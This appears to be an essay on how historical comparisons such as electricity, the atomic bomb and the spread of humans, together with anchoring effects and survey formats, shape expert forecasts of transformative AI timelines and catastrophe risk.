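# How the choice of historical comparisons shapes expert predictions about transformative AI

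## How the past enters a forecast about AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The people who try to forecast it, including AI researchers, economists and professional forecasters, have no earlier case to study, so they draw on other parts of the past, such as the spread of electricity, the building of the atomic bomb, and the appearance of humans among the other large animals. They choose different comparisons and also reach different conclusions. Informed people who use the same AI systems and read the same measurements disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, and widely about how likely it is to end in disaster.

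Experts mostly make two kinds of forecast about AI. One is a timeline, which estimates when a given level of AI will arrive, usually as a probability distribution over years. The other is a probability of catastrophe. The most extreme case is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, though many survey questions concern less severe outcomes.

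Some of the shortest timelines of late 2026 come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than give it up and keep the best human researchers in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

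The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of much slower progress. The institute polls a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it around 2050. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

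Timing explains part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues wrote half a year after the panel, and a new report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, influenced them most. The report put Anthropic's rate of progress at about twice its historical level. But in August, before that report, the most bullish of them already gave even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. Differences in definition are also unlikely to account for twenty years. The panel's bar for skill is lower than "better than top experts", while its cost limit and its demand for majority agreement push the date back somewhat.

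Estimates of the danger from AI depend heavily on how fast people expect it to progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. So two people who agree about how dangerous fast AI would be can still give very different estimates of the overall risk, because they disagree about whether fast AI is coming.

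Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and its human authors checked, find that much of the disagreement in this field is about words. Some people forecast the first system with a capability, others its deployment, others a visible change in the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. But a good deal of disagreement is left over even among people who share a definition, a training, an employer and a body of data. In one 2025 survey that the report cites, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance or better of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30% or less. (The optimists did not have to wait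 long: Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes how a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis that November.)

Disputes about AI's future quickly turn to history. On 19 October 2026, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) published a lecture that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave to economists and bankers. Clark argued from AI's recent work at the frontier of science, and he thinks it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", the point at which technological change becomes so fast that it remakes human life almost at once. On the same day, the economist John Quiggin compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away. His article, *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), relies mostly on a book review he wrote in 2005.

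### Analogues, classes, rates and curves

Suppose someone asks a forecaster in 2026 how AI will have affected society by 2040, and the forecaster thinks first of the spread of electricity. The spread of electricity is then a historical analogue, a single past episode used as a guide to a new case.

The forecaster might go further and group AI with steam power, electricity, the computer and the internet. This group is a reference class, a set of past cases to which the new case supposedly belongs. With several cases instead of one, the forecaster can calculate a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome within the class. If nine out of ten technologies in the class had taken more than twenty years to raise productivity (the figure is invented), the base rate of slow diffusion would be nine in ten. But AI also fits into other classes, such as weapons, or inventions whose promoters oversold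 them, so the forecaster has to decide which class to use. Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem.

A prior is the probability a forecaster starts from before weighing evidence specific to the case. It differs from a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome in a set of past events. A prior may come from a base rate, a hunch, or a general maxim like the one Williams offers on behalf of sceptics, "Crazy things rarely happen." Two people can accept the same base rate and hold different priors because one of them doubts that AI belongs in that set of events.

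An outside-view forecast relies on the record of similar past cases, while an inside-view forecast relies on the particular causes and details of the case at hand, such as how much computing power the laboratories can buy or which parts of AI research a machine can already do. The two approaches can give very different dates. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the main quantitative models of AI timelines as of around 2022. Its preferred inside-view model used the human brain and biological evolution as guides to estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine with human abilities, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. The median was 2052. Its preferred outside-view model used almost none of that information, only a sensible starting probability, the effort spent on AI so far, and the fact that nobody had succeeded yet. That median fell after 2100. Both dates now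 look old, but the gap is instructive because the same small team of reviewers found both models worth taking seriously.

Forecasters can also extrapolate a trend, which means continuing a measured curve. People who forecast AI often classify this as taking the outside view, but the two methods differ. Taking the outside view means asking how other cases turned out, whereas extrapolating a trend means assuming that the case at hand will continue on its earlier course.

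The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolates a trend in AI performance, which doesn't require comparing AI with earlier technologies such as electricity. METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. This length has been doubling at a fairly regular pace. To get a date from the trend, a forecaster needs a doubling time and a threshold. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his threshold for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one. These changes, together with new data, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

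He did have to decide which stretch of the curve to trust. Williams gives the doubling time as roughly seven months measured from 2019, and three to four months measured from 2024. Choosing a starting year is a much smaller decision than choosing between electricity and the atomic bomb as comparisons, but both are decisions about which part of the past to use.

### One forecaster, three starting points

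The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AI in 2040 using the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level ranking of technologies by social impact, which gives past technologies as examples of each level. On average, the experts gave a 35% probability to the level of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. A single forecaster can arrive at the same range of answers by starting from different historical comparisons.

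One historical comparison for AI is electricity. Sarma and colleagues note that in American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after electric power was first adopted. If AI's adoption began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a forecaster who assumes the same lag should expect the largest gains to come just after 2040. The comparison is reassuring about human control, since a power grid has no aims and people decide where the wires go. It also suggests harms like fires, electrocutions and displaced workers, which are serious but come piecemeal and leave regulators and engineers time to respond. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a developed form of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they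 expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, with people and organisations in charge throughout. If they are right, they expect the harms to be those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality.

An adoption delay based on the history of electrification may be too long for AI. Factory owners in 1900 had to rebuild their factories to take full advantage of electric power. Sarma and colleagues point out that software spreads almost instantly over existing networks (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch) and that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

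The same forecaster could instead start from the atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and in August 1945 the United States destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons. The laboratory result changed the world in under seven years, so 2040 looks distant by comparison. The bomb also came from one concentrated, secret project and did not have to spread slowly through the economy. People kept control of it, but they were very few, and their rivals were racing to catch up. The weapon had no goals of its own, so the danger came from governments, accidents and misread signals, and it still does. A forecaster who reasons from this case will put a fair amount of probability on sudden harm to millions and will take an interest in treaties and inspections, but will learn rather little about wages or economic growth.

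The arrival of humans is a stranger comparison because the newcomer is not a tool. As people spread out of Africa, many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas went extinct, including giant ground sloths and mammoths. Researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to hunting and how much to climate. The animals never had any control over humans, and humans did not need to hate them to harm them. If anything protected a species, it was being useful to people or living somewhere people did not want. If AI is to humanity as humans were to the sloths, the harm at issue is human extinction, and nobody controls the AI.

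The implications for speed are much less clear. The human expansion took tens of thousands of years, which is far too slow to be a guide to 2040. A forecaster can reply that it was fast compared with the rate at which large animals evolve new defences, and that this ratio is what should carry over to AI, with machines improving quickly and human institutions adapting slowly. That may be right, but the forecaster has then added a theory about which feature of the episode matters, and that theory needs evidence from outside the episode.

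The same is true, less visibly, of the other two. A forecaster could in principle use electricity to estimate how long factories and offices take to reorganise, the bomb to consider what rival states do with a decisive weapon, and the human expansion to consider what can happen to a less capable party when a more capable one arrives. But someone who picks electricity for its pace of adoption may also assume, without noticing, that AI will be as harmless, and someone who picks the sloth for its helplessness may assume that humans will share its fate. Even the panel's scale allows this, because it ranks only the size of an impact. An expert who gives 11% to "the rise of humans" hasn't said who survives.

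### Three questions to keep apart

The disagreement about AI involves three separate questions, so these three starting points don't show that it is simply a disagreement about history.

**Do forecasters who disagree cite different episodes?** Sometimes they clearly do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity, and they describe the view they oppose as one that treats AI as "akin to a separate species", which is close to the human-arrival comparison. Quiggin cites fusion. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted an impact greater than that of the Industrial Revolution, but they used that comparison to indicate the size of the impact. They based the course of events on trend extrapolations, war games and experience inside an AI company. The simple models that Lifland and colleagues list in November 2026 are mostly extrapolations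 of recent measurements. In these cases, one side argues from historical episodes and the other from trends, rather than each side citing a different episode.

When people with long timelines mention electricity, the comparison may have led them to expect slow change, or they may have chosen it to illustrate what they already expected. Which of these happened is hard to tell from a text. Quiggin's essay, for example, mentions fusion in its subtitle, but the part he considers most relevant to the present debate is an economic argument about computing costs and demand. He would presumably keep that argument even if he gave up the comparison.

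A forecaster's choice of historical episode and their forecast may also both result from a third belief. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Someone who expects this process to start soon will, for that reason, both reject the comparison with electricity and forecast an early date for transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think it is hard even to understand one of these worldviews while committed to the other, and hard to find a middle ground between them. If they are right, the choice of episode usually comes with other beliefs that could affect the forecast. To isolate the episode's effect, a researcher would have to give different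 episodes to similar people and see whether this changes their estimates.

A historical episode can influence a forecast without making it biased. The slow electrification of factories is evidence about how economies absorb a new technology, and a forecaster who had never heard of it should change their estimate on learning about it. Ignoring the past can also be a mistake. Psychologists call it anchoring when a value or example someone has already encountered pulls their estimate further than the information in it justifies. Calling the influence of electricity a bias therefore requires an independent view of how much a forecaster should learn from it, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that as well.

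A forecaster who copies the forty-year lag without accounting for software's faster spread has clearly used the evidence badly, whatever the right date turns out to be. There is also a clear error if a forecaster considers electricity, the atomic bomb and the arrival of humans, but would have given a different probability if the comparisons had come up in a different order. The order contains no information about AI, so at least one of the two probabilities must be wrong.

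## How a number or example shown first pulls an estimate

An uninformative starting number can move an estimate. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Each participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

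Psychologists measure the strength of this pull with the anchoring index, which divides the shift in the answers by the distance between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor) = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. If researchers asked one group whether transformative AI will arrive before or after 2030, asked another group the same about 2100, and then asked everyone for a date, an index of 0.36 would mean that the two median dates were about 25 years apart. This is only an illustration, because an index found with one question may not hold for another. But 25 years is roughly the gap between competing forecasts that serious people now defend.

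People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Some saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and others saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the right answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from there, but not by nearly enough.

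Another of their experiments is closer to what forecasters do. One group considered 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and for each named a value that they thought had only a 10% chance of being too high (or, for some questions, too low). A second group saw the first group's median values and stated the odds that each was too high or too low. The two tasks are logically equivalent, so the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1. Neither group was well calibrated. Outcomes to which the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, and outcomes to which the second group gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time. Anyone who surveys experts about AI must likewise choose between asking for the year by which some capability has a 10% chance of arriving and asking for the chance that it arrives by a given year.

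### How an anchor might work

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, decides whether the true value is higher or lower, and moves in that direction until reaching a value that seems acceptable. Usually a range of values seems acceptable, and the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor. Suppose someone finds any figure from 25% to 45% believable for African countries' share of UN membership. They would stop at 25% if they started from 10%, and at 45% if they started from 65%.

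This explanation works only if the anchor lies outside the acceptable range. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), point out that plausible anchors also move estimates. Northcraft and Neale (1987) found that asking prices of $65,900, $71,900, $77,900 and $83,900 anchored estimates of a house's value. The real listing price was $74,900, so each was within about 12% of it. A person who finds $71,900 believable has no reason to adjust from it and wouldn't know how far to go.

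Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility, in which the anchor changes which facts a person recalls. When people are asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, hardly anyone knows the length, so they test the idea that it might be about 3,000 miles. To do that, they may picture the river running the whole way from the north of the United States to the south. If the question mentions 200 miles instead, they need only think of Louisiana. When they are then asked how long the river is, they answer with what is already in mind, which fits the anchor.

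To check this, Strack and Mussweiler recruited 32 university students in Würzburg and asked half of them about the Brandenburg Gate and half about Cologne Cathedral. A student might first say whether the Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, then estimate either its height or its width. Others got a low anchor of 25 metres. If the number alone pulled the estimates, changing the dimension between questions should make no difference. But the high and low anchors left estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart when both questions were about the same dimension, and only 0.24 apart when the dimension changed. The researchers had also told the students that the anchors were random. Each condition had only about eight students, though, so the study is weak evidence for a theory of how memory works.

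Selective accessibility is the more natural explanation of how a historical episode could move a forecast, because an episode mostly supplies facts rather than a date or probability that a forecaster could adjust. (Someone who takes the forty-year lag from electrification and subtracts a decade is an exception.) A forecaster who wonders whether AI is like electricity will look for similarities, such as the cost of reorganising a workplace and the shortage of people who understand the new machines. Those facts then come to mind easily when the forecaster estimates a date. A forecaster who wonders whether AI is like the atomic bomb will instead have recalled secrecy, rivalry and a single decisive test.

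That is plausible, but the evidence for the mechanism has weakened since 1997. Some later work supported it, including Bahník and Strack's *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (2016). But *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) found no evidence for it in five experiments. Four used a test that earlier researchers had treated as a signature of selective accessibility, and the fifth used a different method. Harris and colleagues still described anchoring itself as robust. They also questioned whether some of the earlier tests had a sound theoretical basis, which makes both the earlier positive results and the failures to replicate them less informative.

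*Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* describes an experiment that comes closer still to the historical case. People compared a target with an anchor, then named an example from the target's category. If anchors call matching cases to mind, a high anchor should lead people to name examples with high values, but the researchers did not find this effect.

The older explanation is no better supported. It requires people to adjust in one direction from an anchor, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that they do. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist* examines a compromise, in which people mostly adjust from anchors they produce themselves and mostly recall matching facts when somebody else supplies the anchor. So the effect is reliable, but psychologists don't agree on what explains it. The wheel experiment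 alone doesn't justify inferring that a mention of Hiroshima shortens AI timelines. Experiments that cue people with actual historical episodes are better evidence on that point.

### Professionals and replications

Many anchoring experiments use students who know and care little about the question. Northcraft and Neale also tested estate agents to see whether expertise protects people from anchoring. The agents inspected the house and received an information packet that included the asking price. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman puts their anchoring index at 41%, compared with 48% for business students with no property experience. The agents maintained that the asking price hadn't influenced them.

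The agents' denial is more damaging than the asking price's effect on their valuations. A seller who asks for $83,900 may know something about the house, so an agent who took some account of that price wasn't necessarily making a mistake. But the agents misdescribed how they had reached their valuations.

Studies of sentencing raise the same difficulty. Bahník and Strack list prosecutors' demands, caps on punitive damages and sentencing guidelines as possible anchors in court. All three carry information, and guidelines are supposed to influence the sentence. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) avoided this problem by having legal professionals throw dice to set the prosecutor's demand in an invented shoplifting case. The dice were loaded to show a total of three or nine. The average sentence was about eight months after a nine and about five after a three. The dice carried no information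 about the case, so the difference can't be a response to evidence. However, the participants were a few dozen lawyers reading a short file, and it's fair to doubt that a throw of dice would change a judge's sentence for a real defendant by three months.

The basic effect also appears in much larger tests. In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman asked 156 students at Berkeley to estimate 15 quantities, some with a high anchor, some with a low one and some with none. The Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments at many sites, put four of those questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. It reported in 2014 that anchoring was strong on all four.

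Anchoring is weaker in other settings. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins describes an attempt by the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis to repeat a study in which an arbitrary number changed what people would pay for ordinary goods. They found very weak effects on the goods and none on lotteries. Anchoring may be weaker here because people have a better idea of what they would pay for a box of chocolates than of how many babies are born in the United States each day. Forecasting AI seems more like estimating the number of births. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter, cites 1989 work by Scott Plous that found anchoring in estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war, which is about as close as the older literature gets to the probability of an AI catastrophe.

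### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

A survey about human extinction produced a far bigger shift than any of these. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. To compare these people with the public, the institute also recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them similar questions.

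One question was how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100, with extinction defined in the tournament as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Answering in percentages, the public gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls wondering at first whether there had been any point in asking the superforecasters and experts.

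The institute then went back to people from the same sample with a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including these:

- a fair coin lands on tails, 1 in 2
- lightning kills a given person at some point in their life, 1 in 300,000
- a random newborn becomes president of the United States, 1 in 10 million

Respondents then estimated the chance of each catastrophe by filling in X in "1-in-X". The median estimate for human extinction by 2100 fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. An anchoring index would not be useful here because both new answers are indistinguishable from zero on an ordinary percentage scale.

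The Forecasting Research Institute changed both the format and the examples at once. The format may have affected the answers, since percentages may suggest numbers between 1 and 99, while "1 in X" may remind people of lotteries. Or the format may have had no effect, and the examples about lightning strikes and presidents may have lowered the answers. Readers who discussed the result under the institute's announcement disagreed about which was more likely. One suggested testing this by giving some people the rare events as percentages and others the 1-in-X format with common events, such as a die landing on five or an American dying in a car accident (1 in 100). A third possibility is that people who have already answered 5% assume that answer was wrong when a researcher asks them again and shows them a list of very small numbers.

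Karger told Rodriguez that the institute had since tried a version with the rarest examples removed. Several respondents chose the lowest number on the new list. So for these people at least, 1 in 15 million just meant "very unlikely", and they took the number from the bottom of whichever list they were shown. The 5% may not be a careful estimate either. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said in an interview that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. Asked whether that meant she put the chance at zero, she answered, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

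Similar percentages in other surveys are not reassuring either, because people may be picking a fairly low number from the range that a percentage scale suggests. If so, surveys that use percentages will get similar results whatever their respondents believe. *public opinion about existential risk* reports a study of 395 Americans whose median estimate for human extinction within 100 years was also 5%. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, the median for extinction from AI was 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%.

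### Would experts move as far?

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, thought that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on the questions and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. Both points seem right to me about the direction of the difference.

 

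Another reader replied that even a smaller effect could transform the results. If the new format lowered the experts' estimate of AI extinction by four orders of magnitude instead of nearly six, their 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. A drop of three orders of magnitude would take the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. Few people would cite either figure as a reason for urgent action. As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the alternative format on experts or superforecasters, so the argument that their settled views protect them was untested. The estate agents' settled views about houses had protected them only a little.

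Asking about a remote danger may itself distort the answer. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, notes that people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until somebody makes them think about one, and then overestimate its probability. As a remedy, the institute was considering giving forecasters a comparison value, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and asking whether their own estimate is higher or lower. This may help people who can't tell one tiny probability from another. But Tversky and Kahneman asked the same higher-or-lower question about the number on the wheel, so the comparison value could also pull the forecaster's estimate towards it.

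Psychologists call a list of comparison risks a risk ladder. Before *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, researchers had systematically studied ladders only as a way to tell people about risks, and had hardly studied them as a way to elicit estimates. Karger prefers to test formats on questions with known answers, such as the chance that a bee or wasp sting kills an American, and see which format produces the most accurate estimates. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others. This approach assumes that a format that works for bee stings also works for human extinction, but accuracy on questions with known answers is still a better basis for choosing a format than how plausible the resulting estimates seem.

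### Telling anchoring from learning

A forecaster who changes an estimate after hearing something may have learned from it. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, gives the example of asking one group of people whether Elvis was older or younger than 45 when he died, and another group whether he was older or younger than 75. The first group will guess a lower age, but they might reasonably suppose that the questioner chose 45 for a reason. People who see a number come up on a wheel they believe is fair can't suppose that it was chosen for a reason.

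Collins uses the distinction to criticise an experiment in which people predicted whether students would pass a class, with advice from an AI model. The experimenters told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match, but the model they then used was right only about 60% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who didn't, which the experimenters called anchoring bias. Collins replies that people who saw the advice also did better when the model was right, and that it is sensible to trust an adviser that appears to be right 85% of the time. He thinks people more often give good advice too little weight. Forecasters can also give historical comparisons too little weight, so an estimate that never changes is not evidence of rationality.

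Bayes' rule makes the test exact. Suppose the question is whether AI's largest productivity gains will come after 2040 or before. On receiving new evidence, a rational forecaster updates as follows:

new odds of "after" = old odds × (probability of the evidence if "after" is true / probability of the evidence if "before" is true)

A wheel is equally likely to stop at 65 whichever hypothesis is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and any change in the odds is anchoring. The slow electrification of American factories is evidence, because a long lag is more likely if economies generally need decades to absorb a new technology, and in that case AI's gains will probably come late too. Suppose a forecaster who has never heard of the lag gives late gains a 50% chance, then learns of it and on balance judges the ratio to be 1.5. She should move to 60%. If she moves to 85%, the extra 25 percentage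 points are anchoring, and if she stays at 50%, she has ignored evidence.

In practice a colleague can defend a ratio of 4, which would justify moving to 80%. How she heard about the episode also matters. If someone who knows AI well brings up electricity, their choice of that example is evidence in addition to the facts about factories. The tournament's participants faced a similar problem with numbers. Their briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. Earlier forecasts are evidence, but if the forecasters had read each other's work, four identical answers are much weaker evidence than four independent ones, and participants couldn't easily tell how much weaker.

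A researcher can avoid arguing about the ratio by designing an experiment in which the justified difference is zero. The researcher recruits forecasters who can already describe both the electrification of industry and the Manhattan Project, has a computer randomly choose which one each person reads about, tells them the choice was random, and then asks for their timelines. The forecasters learn no new facts from the reading and, because the choice was random, nothing about what anyone else thinks. A reminder could justify a change in one person's estimate by restoring evidence they had neglected, but every participant knew both histories and should have used both. The two groups should therefore give the same dates on average, regardless of how relevant electrification is to AI.

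## How a remembered episode shapes the reading of a new case

A forecaster gets much more from reading about the Manhattan Project than from seeing a random number spun on a wheel. The history has characters (refugee physicists, a general, a wartime enemy), a chain of causes and an ending. It suggests answers to questions about AI that nobody has asked her yet, such as who will try to steal the technology and whether its inventors will regret it.

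### Which parts of the past people carry over

No two cases match in everything, so anyone who compares AI with the bomb has to leave out most of the bomb's history. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory describes how people choose what to keep. Clement and Gentner (1989), in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, illustrate it with the comparison between electric circuits and plumbing. People who learn about circuits this way carry over relations, such as the dependence of flow on pressure, and ignore features of the pipes themselves, such as being hollow. Water and electricity also share relations that nobody takes to be the point of the comparison, such as reaching people across a city and costing money. According to the theory, people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, usually a causal one, that they can find in both cases.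 Gentner calls this preference systematicity.

Clement and Gentner used invented creatures in their test so that participants' existing beliefs wouldn't affect the results. Participants read about the Tams, which use their underbellies to grind minerals out of the rock they live on. A Tam sometimes stops using its underbelly because it has exhausted one spot and has to move. A grown Tam's underbelly also can't work on a new rock because it has adapted to the old one. Participants then read about robots that use probes to gather data on planets. The robots sometimes stop using their probes, and the probes can't work on a new planet. In one version, the robots stopped for the same reason as the Tams, because they had exhausted the data in one place. Their probes failed on new planets for a different reason, because they were too delicate to survive the flight.

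When the researchers asked which of the two matches belonged in the analogy, participants preferred the one with the shared cause. In two further experiments, participants predicted a new fact, and they chose one that followed from a shared cause over an equally plausible one. The researchers also swapped the causes in one version to check that people didn't simply find one of the facts more interesting.

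A forecaster who applies the theory to the atomic bomb and AI would compare causal relations such as these:

| The atomic bomb | AI | Does the relation carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that Germany would build a bomb first made the United States hurry. | Companies and governments cite their rivals' progress as a reason to hurry. | Yes |
| A bomb needed uranium or plutonium that only huge plants could produce, so few states could build one. | The strongest models need huge numbers of advanced chips, so few companies can train one. | Partly: anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. |
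| A government paid for the bomb and kept it secret, so the project had no customers to satisfy. | Companies build most AI and sell it to the public. | No |
| The weapon either exploded or did not, so one test in July 1945 settled whether it worked. | Systems improve at different tasks at different times. | No |
| A finished bomb could not help to design the next one. | AI systems can do some of the work of building their successors. | No |
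| A bomb stayed where it was until people decided to use it. | An AI agent can choose and carry out a series of actions. | No |

The link between rivalry and haste carries over well from the bomb to AI, but the timeline does not. Less than seven years passed between the splitting of the uranium atom and Hiroshima because a wartime government spent freely on a single physical goal. A forecaster who expects the same timeline for AI without the same causes is like someone who expects the robots' probes to fail on a new planet because a Tam's underbelly fails on a new rock. The expectation may be right, but the comparison gives no reason to hold it. The differences between the cases could also make AI either faster or slower than the bomb. If AI can speed up its own development, it may advance faster, but a technology with no single decisive test may take longer to change the world.

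Structure-mapping theory describes what people find natural to carry over from a remembered case to a new one, which may still be wrong. Clement and Gentner cite earlier experiments in which people judged a comparison sounder when its matches formed a more connected system. A well-connected story can therefore feel convincing before anyone has checked that its causes also operate in the new case.

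### How a case comes to mind

People compare the causes in two cases fairly well once they have both in front of them, but they are less careful about which past case they think of. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, review experiments in which the case people recalled depended heavily on surface resemblances, including ones with no causal importance.

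Early in the First World War, Woodrow Wilson feared that disputes over shipping would lead to war with Britain, as they had in 1812 under James Madison. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, quotes his reasoning: "Madison and I are the only two Princeton men that have become President."

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether such accidents affect judgment. In the first two of three experiments, he asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate hypothetical college players. Some descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The sportswriters and coaches rated the players with such comparisons higher, although judging players was part of their job.

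In the third experiment, 42 political science undergraduates read about an invented crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democratic neighbour, then recommended what the United States should do. Gilovich kept the strategic facts the same but changed details that should have made no difference. In one version, the expected invasion was a "Blitzkrieg", refugees were fleeing in boxcars, and officials gave a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, the invasion was a "Quickstrike", refugees were fleeing in small boats, and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall. (Rusk was US Secretary of State during the Vietnam War.) Students who read the version that echoed the Second World War recommended more forceful intervention. Yet the two groups gave much the same answers when Gilovich asked how similar the crisis was to each war.

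The name of a hall doesn't indicate whether an intervention will succeed, so the two groups should have made the same recommendations on average. One could object that "Blitzkrieg" hints at what the experimenter has in mind, and that students are used to taking hints. The sample was also small. Still, the similarity ratings raise a problem for studying AI forecasts. If people can act on a resemblance without reporting it, a list of the historical episodes that forecasters cite may leave out some that influenced them. Newspapers that call an AI programme a "Manhattan Project" could affect readers who would deny that AI is much like the bomb.

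### Casting the parts

In the months before the Gulf War of 1991, supporters of war said Saddam Hussein was another Hitler, and opponents said the Gulf would be another Vietnam. In the first two days of the war, Spellman and Holyoak asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and to name the Second World War counterparts of Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George Bush.

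Many of the students knew too little about the Second World War to answer, and only 42 gave answers the researchers could use in the main analysis. Of these, 21 matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States with its wartime self, while 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight matched Bush with the leader of one country and the United States with another. The choice also affected the students' other matches. Among those who matched the United States with its wartime self and found a counterpart for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain. Nobody who had matched the United States with Britain chose Britain again for Saudi Arabia, and most chose France.

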